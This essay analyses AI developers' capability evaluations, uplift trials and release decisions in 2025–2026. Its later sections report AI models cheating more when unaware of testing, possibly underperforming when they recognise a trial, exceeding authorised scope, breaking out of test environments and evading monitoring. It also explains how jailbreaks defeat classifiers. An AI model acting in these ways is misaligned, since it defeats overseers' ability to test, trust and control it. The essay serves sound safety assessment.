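A developer tests a model with the prompts and software that its staff know about, and users may later find better ones. Kasirzadeh notes that, without changing the model itself, people can give it more computing time for each answer or build scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out that prompting models to reason step by step has already brought out abilities that researchers thought the models lacked. OpenAI accepts the point, so it treats one round of elicitation, or trying to draw out a model's abilities, as giving only a lower bound on what the model can do.

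Testers may also fail to elicit a model's best performance during a study. The outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined a biological design task on which Anthropic compared the model with people. The people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens (small chunks of text), which would cost about $50 at the price of a related model. The reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times more resources and suspected that Mythos 5.1 would have scored higher with a bigger budget.

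Developers can reply that, unlike most attackers, they can remove a model's refusals and train it further. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) agrees that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs. But an attacker who steals the weights can do the same things, and the paper cites experts who think determined states could steal them.

This objection limits how long a result stays valid more than it undermines the result itself. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the test when a better method appears. It can also leave a safety margin, but the size needed depends on how much the tools will improve, which nobody knows in advance.

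### Results that arrive late

Anthropic supported the laboratory trial hoping to settle how much its models help novices. The trial began in June 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic concedes that the evidence is still ambiguous, especially because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

The delay matters much more for a reassuring result than for a worrying one. If a trial finds that a model helps people a lot, the result stays useful because the model's successors probably help at least as much. But when a trial finds little help, the next model may still help a lot.

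Researchers can partly update an old trial without repeating it, as Rodriguez and colleagues did with models from 2026, but such an update doesn't show how many people would now succeed in the laboratory.

Another option is to run long trials on a fixed schedule. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) give the example of one every six months. If each trial took eight months from first session to publication, as the 2025 trial did, the latest published result would always concern models from 8 to 14 months earlier. A developer could see the data somewhat sooner.

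The objection is a nearly decisive reason not to rely on a long trial for a company's newest model. It is weaker against a two-day planning trial, which can fit into the weeks before a launch. It doesn't apply when the decision is about the version researchers tested, such as whether to publish the weights of an older model.

### Volunteers and attackers

A trial's average result can obscure a large effect on a few people. Suppose 100 volunteers each have a 5% chance of completing a task without a model. The model doesn't help 98 of them, but it raises the chance of success for the other two, who are unusually able, to 80%. The average rises only from 5% to 6.5%, which a trial of this size would almost certainly miss. If able people are also the most likely to attempt an attack, the average badly understates the risk.

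According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), states and similarly well-resourced groups may gain less from a model in relative terms, because they are already capable, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. As an invented example, a model might triple a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% and raise a state laboratory's chance from 40% to 50%. The laboratory's chance rises by only a quarter, but its gain of 10 percentage points per attempt is fifty times the novice's.

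The cases of biological misuse in Anthropic's threat intelligence report suggest that trained attackers are more than a theoretical concern. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, described the findings as examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Only one of the report's misuse cases, which cover several kinds of harm, involved Anthropic's strongest classes of model. The biological cases don't show how much the models helped, but a trial with undergraduates would provide little evidence about trained attackers.

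Defenders can answer that a trial only has to match the threshold it is testing. Gupta and colleagues note that developers' frameworks largely set this kind of threshold for non-experts. They therefore turned the threshold into criteria for who may take part, which parts of an attack the plans must cover, and what counts as expert-level instruction and material uplift. If the participants meet the criteria, a critic worried about trained scientists should ask for another threshold and another trial. Anthropic has both, since it also tests whether its models help biologists with PhDs.

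That answer works for novices and, at greater expense, for trained scientists, but not for states. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* warns that evaluators might not match a state's resources and expertise, and can't easily find out how capable a state is because that information is classified. Even in trials with novices, researchers should report the best participants' results as well as the average, although a small trial will include very few exceptional people.

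### The untested parts of an attack

Every trial uses a stand-in for part of an attack. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that researchers find it hard to design a good stand-in and to judge how good it is. Ho and Berg explain that a laboratory trial may overestimate uplift if its tasks are too simple or if it supplies equipment that attackers would struggle to get. They add that it may underestimate uplift if it ends too soon or if the volunteers are less determined than a real attacker.

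Incomplete coverage is sometimes harmless. If a trial shows that people can't complete one essential step even with the model's help, the developer doesn't need to test the others.

Trials rarely show that a step is out of reach. More often they find that the model makes little difference to that step, and the model may still help a lot with other steps. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of setting up a laboratory and then a 5% chance of succeeding at the work, for an overall chance of 0.25%. If a model triples the chance of setting up the laboratory and has no effect on the work, the overall chance rises to 0.75%. A trial in a laboratory that researchers had already set up would find no uplift.

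Attackers may also find a way around a difficult step. Collman and colleagues argue that any one of several abilities could be enough to make an engineered pathogen. A model might have deep practical knowledge of biology, or learn new skills very quickly, or plan well and delegate the work. A developer that tests only for knowledge of biology could miss the other abilities.

The objection therefore applies unless the developer has separate evidence that every plausible route goes through the tested step. Experts can provide some of that evidence for today's methods, but they will find it harder to anticipate routes a more capable model might open.

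### Rare disasters and small samples

A trial can also miss a large expected harm if the chance of success is tiny but the death toll would be enormous.

Suppose attackers try 20 times a year to carry out an attack that would kill 100,000 people. A developer gives 150 volunteers a model and a realistic stand-in task, and all of them fail. Assuming that attackers and volunteers have the same chance of success, the table shows how little the developer can conclude from this result.

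| True chance of success with the model | Expected deaths a year | Chance that all 150 volunteers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 200 | 98.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 86% |
| 1% | 20,000 | 22% |
| 2% | 40,000 | 5% |

With 95% confidence, the developer can rule out only success rates above about 2%, so the trial is consistent with up to 40,000 expected deaths a year. If the model had raised the chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%, it would have added 1,800 expected deaths a year, and the trial would probably have had the same result.

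To rule out a success rate above 0.1%, about 3,000 people would have to try with the model and all fail. At the 2025 laboratory trial's cost per participant, the study would cost about $37 million, not including a control group.

Researchers can partly solve this problem by measuring each step of an attack separately. If an attack has three steps, each with a 10% chance of success, almost nobody completes all three, but a trial with 150 people per group would have about a 70% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% at one step. The researchers could then multiply the success rates for the steps to estimate the overall chance of success.

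This helps, but it assumes that people who get through one step are no more likely to succeed at the next than newly recruited volunteers. They may be more able, so their chance of success may be higher than the rate measured in a trial with new volunteers. The developer also needs evidence about the number of attempts and the deaths per success before it can put a limit on expected harm.

### Models that act on their own

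An uplift study measures what people do with a model's help. It provides no evidence about whether a model would sabotage its developer's work or break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Few defenders of uplift studies would dispute this, and developers assess the risk from misalignment separately. In a report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also acknowledged errors. It didn't consider them a significant safety risk with that model, but said the same standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable ones.

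A separate assessment works only if the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. There is growing evidence that models can tell when someone is testing them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, June 2026) reported that Neo Research had found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI says its newer models often have it too, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Decoder.

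A model can notice that it is being tested and still behave normally, so the effect on behaviour matters more than how often models notice. Anthropic has tried to measure something close to this effect by examining the internal workings of its models during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method, in which a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice it made.

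| Model | Audit transcripts that scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed what Mythos 5.2 did. If the model was only a little more polite in 43% of audits, the finding would hardly matter. If it was hiding a willingness to cause harm, the audits would be close to worthless.

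In a small outside experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that they could complete by cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A test that was this obvious to Fable 5.2 would have underestimated its usual rate of cheating by a factor of about five.

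The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Models in real tests also aren't usually told so plainly that they are being tested. Still, the model behaved better when it had been told about the test, which is the direction of change that should worry developers most.

Evaluation awareness could also distort studies of misuse. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model may underperform in an uplift trial if it recognises the trial. They suggest this as a possible reason for Claude Opus 4.6's poor result in Anthropic's virology trial, though chance is at least as plausible. A planning trial may be easier for a model to recognise than a laboratory trial, in which volunteers spend weeks asking the kinds of questions students ask.

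Developers can make tests more realistic and watch how models behave outside them. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour. A model that can't distinguish a test from ordinary work would have to behave well in both to avoid detection.

But OpenAI doesn't expect monitoring to work indefinitely. The highest loss-of-control tier in its legal document describes a model so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". A developer could hardly use the same monitoring to show that a model had not reached that tier. No evidence so far shows that a model has deliberately given trial participants bad advice, so the results of past uplift trials are probably not seriously wrong for this reason, but it will be harder to assume this about future models.

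### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic wrote its first policy, it expected that a model would clearly cross a capability threshold and that it could then use the evidence to persuade others to act. Instead, it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. Its example of this "zone of ambiguity" is biology, where quick tests no longer show that the risk is low but don't show that it is high either.

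Luca Righetti's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) described the same problem a year and a half earlier. Righetti observed that, because passing a test proves so little, companies write a harder one, which the next model also passes. He expected the argument to continue even if a laboratory study found that a model helped people, because sceptics could reply that most terrorists have no proper laboratory and face other obstacles.

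The 2025 laboratory trial was ambiguous for a different reason. It found no significant uplift, but it was small, and readers disagreed about what the result meant. Some took it as proof that practical skill is a barrier, while others concluded only that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough to help. A finding of no significant uplift is therefore reassuring only if the trial is large and recent.

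Ho and Berg examined the biology tests of eight AI companies in June 2025 and reached a similar conclusion about the evidence as a whole. Models had matched or exceeded expert scores on nearly all the public question sets. On the hardest set, which covered practical problems in virology, expert virologists with internet access had averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. A high score on these tests makes it more plausible that a model could help a novice, but doesn't establish that it would.

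Outsiders could not judge many of the companies' other tests. For example, in its planning trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that people with only the internet scored 25% on average, and that one of its thresholds for significant added risk was a fivefold improvement. Taken literally, that would require a score of 125%. Anthropic didn't say whether the scale went above 100%. Ho and Berg doubt that a score's maximum is the kind of dangerous detail that must be kept from attackers. Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about whether they ran biology tests.

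Even so, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stronger protections to Claude Opus 4, and they agreed that the company could no longer rule out the risk. In a paper for RAND, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) went further, concluding from examples that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Their paper strengthens the case for precaution, but the ambiguity remains because examples of good guidance don't measure how many users would succeed.

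Newer critiques find the same weakness in other tests. The review of Claude Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace a leading weapons specialist. But that finding relied heavily on the judgment of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and no outside organisation seemed to have checked it. The reviewers thought this level of testing would not be thorough enough for stronger models.

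The problem also arises outside weapons testing. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's complaints included the size and wording of a survey about how people used the models. In August, Anthropic said it was "less confident" than before in an assessment of an unreleased system called Model 2, because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

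A developer whose tests leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous can assume that it is and rely on safeguards. Stein-Perlman, who had argued that companies' test reports didn't support their claims of safety, noted in August 2025 that four leading developers had begun doing this for biological risks. They now said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities, and so had to keep extremists from misusing or stealing the models.

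The change makes an inconclusive study less harmful, but it requires developers to show that their safeguards work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The added risk was probably limited because contractors are a much smaller group than the public, but no uplift study could have revealed that the classifiers were off.

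Precaution may also become too expensive. Anthropic could afford the protections it introduced in 2025, but it doubts that it could provide those needed for much more capable models without help from governments or other companies. A company that can no longer afford to protect against dangers it hasn't confirmed will need much better evidence than it has now about whether its models are safe.

### Could any test be enough?

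Most critics make only the modest claim. Righetti asks for harder tests, and Ho and Berg ask for harder and more transparent ones, which would be pointless if no test could help. OpenAI and Anthropic concede much of that claim in their own documents. Kasirzadeh goes somewhat further, arguing that nobody can test all the ways people might use a model, and that until better methods exist, companies should consider putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to release a highly capable one.

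Collman and colleagues come closest to the strong claim. Their essay appeared in a series in which writers give their own views and not necessarily those of MIRI. They reviewed five frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that all of them implied more confidence than the companies could justify. Their argument has four main parts:

- A developer can list the dangers it foresees, but it has no way of knowing that the list is complete.
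- Tests sometimes miss an ability that a model has, and the frameworks don't adequately allow for this.
- A highly capable model will probably be able to hide its abilities, so the tests are least reliable for the models that matter most.
- None of the companies gives a number for the risk that remains after its safeguards, or for the amount it would accept.

They illustrate the second point by adding missing words to the companies' sentences. For example, they insert "we believe" where Anthropic wrote that a level of protection "is appropriate" for its current models. They want each company to publish estimates of the total risk, how reliable its safeguards are and how often its tests miss things, even if the estimates are guesses. They point out that NASA often publishes both its estimate of the chance of a catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop.

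The companies have since revised several of these frameworks. Anthropic's risk reports now assess the overall level of risk from each threat, which is part of what Collman and colleagues asked for. But the reports use verbal ratings such as "very low" instead of numbers, and METR's review shows that outsiders can find even a verbal rating poorly supported.

One objection to the strong claim is that it would rule out almost every new technology, including new drugs. Collman and colleagues answer that a bad drug or an unsafe car can do only limited damage, whereas they think advanced AI could kill everyone. Suppose testing leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that a developer has missed an ability that will certainly cause harm. The expected loss is 10 deaths if that harm would kill 10,000 people, and eight million deaths if it would kill all eight billion.

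The strong claim is therefore more convincing for some models than for others. A model that fails at simple programming is very unlikely to be hiding the skill to take control of a data centre, so a bounded test can support a claim about it. A low score is much harder to interpret if the model performs at expert level in related fields and can recognise a test, because the model might lack the ability or be concealing it. Collman and colleagues would stop development when a company can't tell which. A developer that continues relies on its safeguards to work even if the test was wrong.

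## What recent release decisions have rested on

Before 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic could usually defend a release by arguing that the new model lacked any catastrophic ability. Since then, that argument has been weak or unavailable for several release decisions, and the companies have relied increasingly on their safeguards.

### Precaution in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3), a set of protections it had not applied to any earlier model. These included classifiers for weapons questions and tighter security for the model's weights. In the two-day planning trial, people with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet, a difference well short of Anthropic's fivefold threshold but too large to dismiss.

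Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out Opus 4 giving novices significant help with known weapons. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that someone might try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

The release also depended on an inability argument, in which Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next level of protection, ASL-4. Obsolete objected that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, including its early-warning tests, by the time it reached ASL-3. The policy in force in May 2025 had general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not those tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Outsiders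 still have trouble checking whether a model is below a given level if the developer hasn't published the tests for that level.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate a computer for the user. OpenAI wrote in the system card (the developer's report on its tests of a new model) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it still treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry. A classifier checked whether a conversation was about biology, and if so, a second, slower model judged whether the content was dangerous.

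Both companies acted reasonably, because wrongly leaving protections off could do far more harm than wrongly putting them on. Suppose that a dangerous model released without extra protections would do 100 times as much harm as the protections themselves, and that the protections would prevent all of the model's harm. A developer should then apply them whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above 1%. In the earlier invented example, a model that failed a good rule-out test still had a 3% chance of having the dangerous ability, so even that result would not justify leaving the protections off. Withholding a model does more harm than adding protections. If it did ten times as much, withholding would be worthwhile only if the developer thought the chance of danger was above 10%.

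A developer that applies protections as a precaution no longer has to establish what its model can do, but it does have to show that the protections would work if the model were dangerous.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research

By February 2026, Anthropic was having similar trouble with its threshold for automated research. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of the automated tests, so they no longer helped show that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought that better tools could turn the model into a substitute for a junior researcher within three months. The company judged that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold but said this was becoming harder to rule out.

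A survey of 16 people is weak evidence. Even if they had been a random sample of the technical staff, a result of zero out of 16 would be consistent with about 17% of the staff holding the opposite view. METR later found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for this risk, which seems fair.

Filters on customers' questions do little about this risk, because the people most likely to automate Anthropic's research are its own employees. As a different precaution, when Anthropic released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk assessment for every stronger model. It therefore didn't have to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold before assessing that risk. The decision to release Opus 4.6 still depended on the staff's judgment of what the model could not do.

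### Claude Mythos 5 and the reworded threshold

From February to June 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos models from general release. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later cited this as a decision made for safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes him as saying it had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, but kept Mythos 5 from general release because of its hacking ability.

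Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with biological and chemical weapons. It still placed the model below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, because it judged that the model could not replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic had results from trials with PhD biologists on the related Mythos Preview, but a judgment about replacing leading specialists depends heavily on those specialists' opinions, and outside reviewers wanted Anthropic to consult more of them.

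Anthropic had reworded CB-2 only two weeks before this verdict. The old test was whether a model could "significantly help" a capable team, and Anthropic then found that Mythos 5 could do something very close to that.

The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic moved the threshold because it saw that its next model was about to cross it. The verdict mattered because Anthropic recommends stronger protections above CB-2. A year earlier, Obsolete had raised this objection more generally, asking what a commitment means if a company can go back on it without public scrutiny.

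The new wording is also defensible. Almost any capable model helps an expert somewhat, and people can disagree about when that help becomes "significant". It is a more concrete question whether a model can do a particular specialist's job. Mythos 5 might also have stayed below the old threshold, because the February wording set a higher bar for potential damage.

Anthropic might have reached the same verdict under the old wording, but the change makes the verdict less informative because readers can't tell how much of it depends on the model's limits and how much on the new definition. A developer that changes a threshold this close to a release should assess the model under both wordings and publish both results.

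### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, so it could no longer argue that the model was safe to release because it lacked dangerous abilities. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limits the full hacking ability to a small group of testers.

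OpenAI's tests of hacking ability affected how it released Astra but did not stop the release. The company had found the dangerous ability and was relying on the model's refusals, classifiers and customer checks to contain it. It remained uncertain how well these protections would work against determined attackers. Misjudging them would also matter more than it would have with Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, which might not have been dangerous even without protections.

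Later that month, OpenAI shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to The Wall Street Journal, internal tests had found that the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

Customer checks and filters for dangerous questions are much less useful against a model that exceeds its instructions, because it might do so even when a trustworthy customer gives it a harmless task. It was unclear how much harm this behaviour could do in ordinary use. The result was enough to stop the release, even though OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no tracked category for misalignment and therefore no capability threshold that the result could have crossed.

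A bad result on an alignment test deserves more weight than a good one. A small experiment by peralice with Fable 5.2 suggested that some models behave better when they know someone is testing them, so a model that behaves well may simply have recognised the test. A model that oversteps its authority in a test will probably do so elsewhere too. OpenAI therefore had fairly good reason to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but it will find it harder to show that a later version is safe.

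### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and limited Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. The company wrote in the system card that it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met its threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing.

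*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains how the statements in the system card and the prospectus can both be true. The system card concerned a single model, while in the prospectus Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the speed of AI progress, and a company can expect that doubling before any particular model has shown it.

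The Financial Times then reported on the eve of the listing that Anthropic had activated part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, according to a short Swedish summary, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The newspaper was probably referring to the same determination. "Activated" could suggest that a released model had failed a test, which is not what Anthropic told investors.

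Some of the evidence may have come from outside Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article, says METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR reportedly attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI doing research. If this is right, Anthropic was already very near the threshold. The article also says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public can't easily check the estimate.

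Anthropic's November determination was more cautious than its February one for Opus 4.6, when it treated the threshold as unmet because its staff did not think the model could replace a researcher. In November, it treated the threshold as met without waiting for a model that could do so. But it made that determination a day after the release of Mythos 5.2.

### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was withholding new models from general release. He had argued in September that developers must slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His second essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation and describes what Anthropic has done voluntarily.

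The company took three separate steps, which headlines tended to merge:

- It postponed general releases until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse.
- It delayed pretraining of its next model (the first and longest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment.
- It began a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt.

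Only the postponement is a release decision, and news reports disagree about how much it covers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the pause applies to some of the company's frontier models. Under the narrower description, Anthropic could release other models in the meantime.

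According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, Anthropic postponed the launches because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse. Amodei also said that no incident had prompted the delay in training. The reason given for the postponement fits the view in his essay that the danger of misuse depends on what safeguards developers put in place "and how they test them".

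It is unclear what would end the pause, since the news reports mention a higher standard for detecting misuse but give no figure, such as the share of dangerous requests that the classifiers must catch. Tech Trenches, a critical blog, complains that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied and that nobody outside the company can verify the original training date. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

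Some critics suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and described the delay as restraint. Tech Trenches itself supplies some evidence against this. In a prospectus filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights, and a false statement there could have had legal consequences. But this evidence supports only the delay in training. The postponed releases are harder to assess, especially since Anthropic had released its newest models three weeks before the announcement.

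### From the model's limits to the developer's safeguards

The table shows how far each decision depended on a claim about what the model could not do.

| Decision | Could the developer argue that the model lacked the ability? | What the decision depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | No longer for known weapons; yes for the next level | New protections, as a precaution |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Not confidently for known biological and chemical threats | New protections, as a precaution |
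| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Yes for automated research, but with growing difficulty | Judgment of staff |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Yes for replacing a leading weapons specialist; no for significant help to skilled teams | Expert judgment, safeguards and limited access |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No for hacking | Refusals and limited access to the full ability |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Not the issue | Withheld because it exceeded its authority in tests |
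| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Yes for automated research, with stated uncertainty | Judgment about the model, and limited access |
| Anthropic's postponed models, November 2026 | Not the issue | Withheld until misuse detection improves |

For known biological weapons and hacking, the two companies have almost entirely stopped arguing that their strongest models are incapable. They still make that argument for the highest thresholds, such as replacing a leading weapons specialist, but with less confidence and often based on expert opinion. A bounded uplift study that found little uplift could once have directly supported a release, but it would be irrelevant for a model like Astra. A useful trial would instead test whether people can get dangerous help from the model with its safeguards on.

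### What it takes to show that safeguards hold

Safeguards have to hold up against people who are trying to defeat them and can keep trying after release, so a single figure for how many harmful requests a classifier blocks isn't enough to show that they work.

Suppose an attacker needs 30 harmful answers, and a classifier blocks 95% of requests for them, each independently of the others. The attacker gets an answer once in every 20 tries on average, so about 600 requests would be enough. On its own, then, a 95% block rate would only slow a patient attacker down. If the developer also closed an account after ten blocked requests, the attacker would need about 57 accounts, and the developer would have many more chances to notice. But somebody who had found a universal jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the classifier every time, would need only 30 requests and would never trigger a block.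 A developer therefore has to measure how often the classifier blocks harmful requests, how quickly repeat offenders are caught, and how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic has made some progress on the last of these. It used to rely heavily on a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached the goal in October, about three months early. The company compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

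Better attackers make for a better test, but finding more jailbreaks doesn't show how many are left. Ecologists have a method for a similar problem. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A developer could do the same with two independent searches for jailbreaks. These figures are invented:

| Found by bounty hunters | Found by automated system | Found by both | Estimated total | Probably still undiscovered |
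|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 30 | 40 × 60 ÷ 30 = 80 | 10 |
| 40 | 60 | 10 | 40 × 60 ÷ 10 = 240 | 150 |

The two searches find the same numbers of jailbreaks in both rows, but the small overlap in the second row suggests that they have missed most of them. The number missed is probably even higher than this estimate, because both searches will tend to miss jailbreaks that are hard for anyone to find.

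The safeguards also have to run wherever people use the model, as the gap in Anthropic's coverage of its contractors showed. A developer needs to check regularly which users and products its safeguards cover.

Limits on access can fail too. Freedom Bunker reports that a group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview on its first day, although Anthropic had withheld the model from the public. If so, a developer that releases a model only to vetted customers needs evidence that the vetting is sound and that nobody else can use the model.

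The classifiers also don't help once somebody has stolen the weights. Anthropic has reportedly fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The number shows that the company is looking hard but, as with jailbreaks, not how many problems remain. Attempted break-ins by skilled outside testers would be better evidence, particularly if Anthropic reported the failures as well as the successes.

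If a model might misbehave by itself, the developer has to show that its monitoring would stop the model in time. In the September incident at OpenAI, the alarm came too late to keep the model off the internet. The relevant comparison is between how long it takes someone to stop the model after an alarm and how long the model needs to do damage.

Developers currently produce most of this evidence about their own models. Amodei wants a law that would have government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security, and would let regulators block a release. He would also let an agency stop models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match, though Diario TI points out that he doesn't specify those levels.

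In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports independent audits but doubts that required reports and tests would have much force, because a company could write a report that met the rules but revealed little. He also wants Amodei to make a much better case that Anthropic can build AI safely. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside evaluators work inside the company, but thezvi says they have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who can't see what the classifiers missed has little basis for judging whether Anthropic is ready to end its pause.
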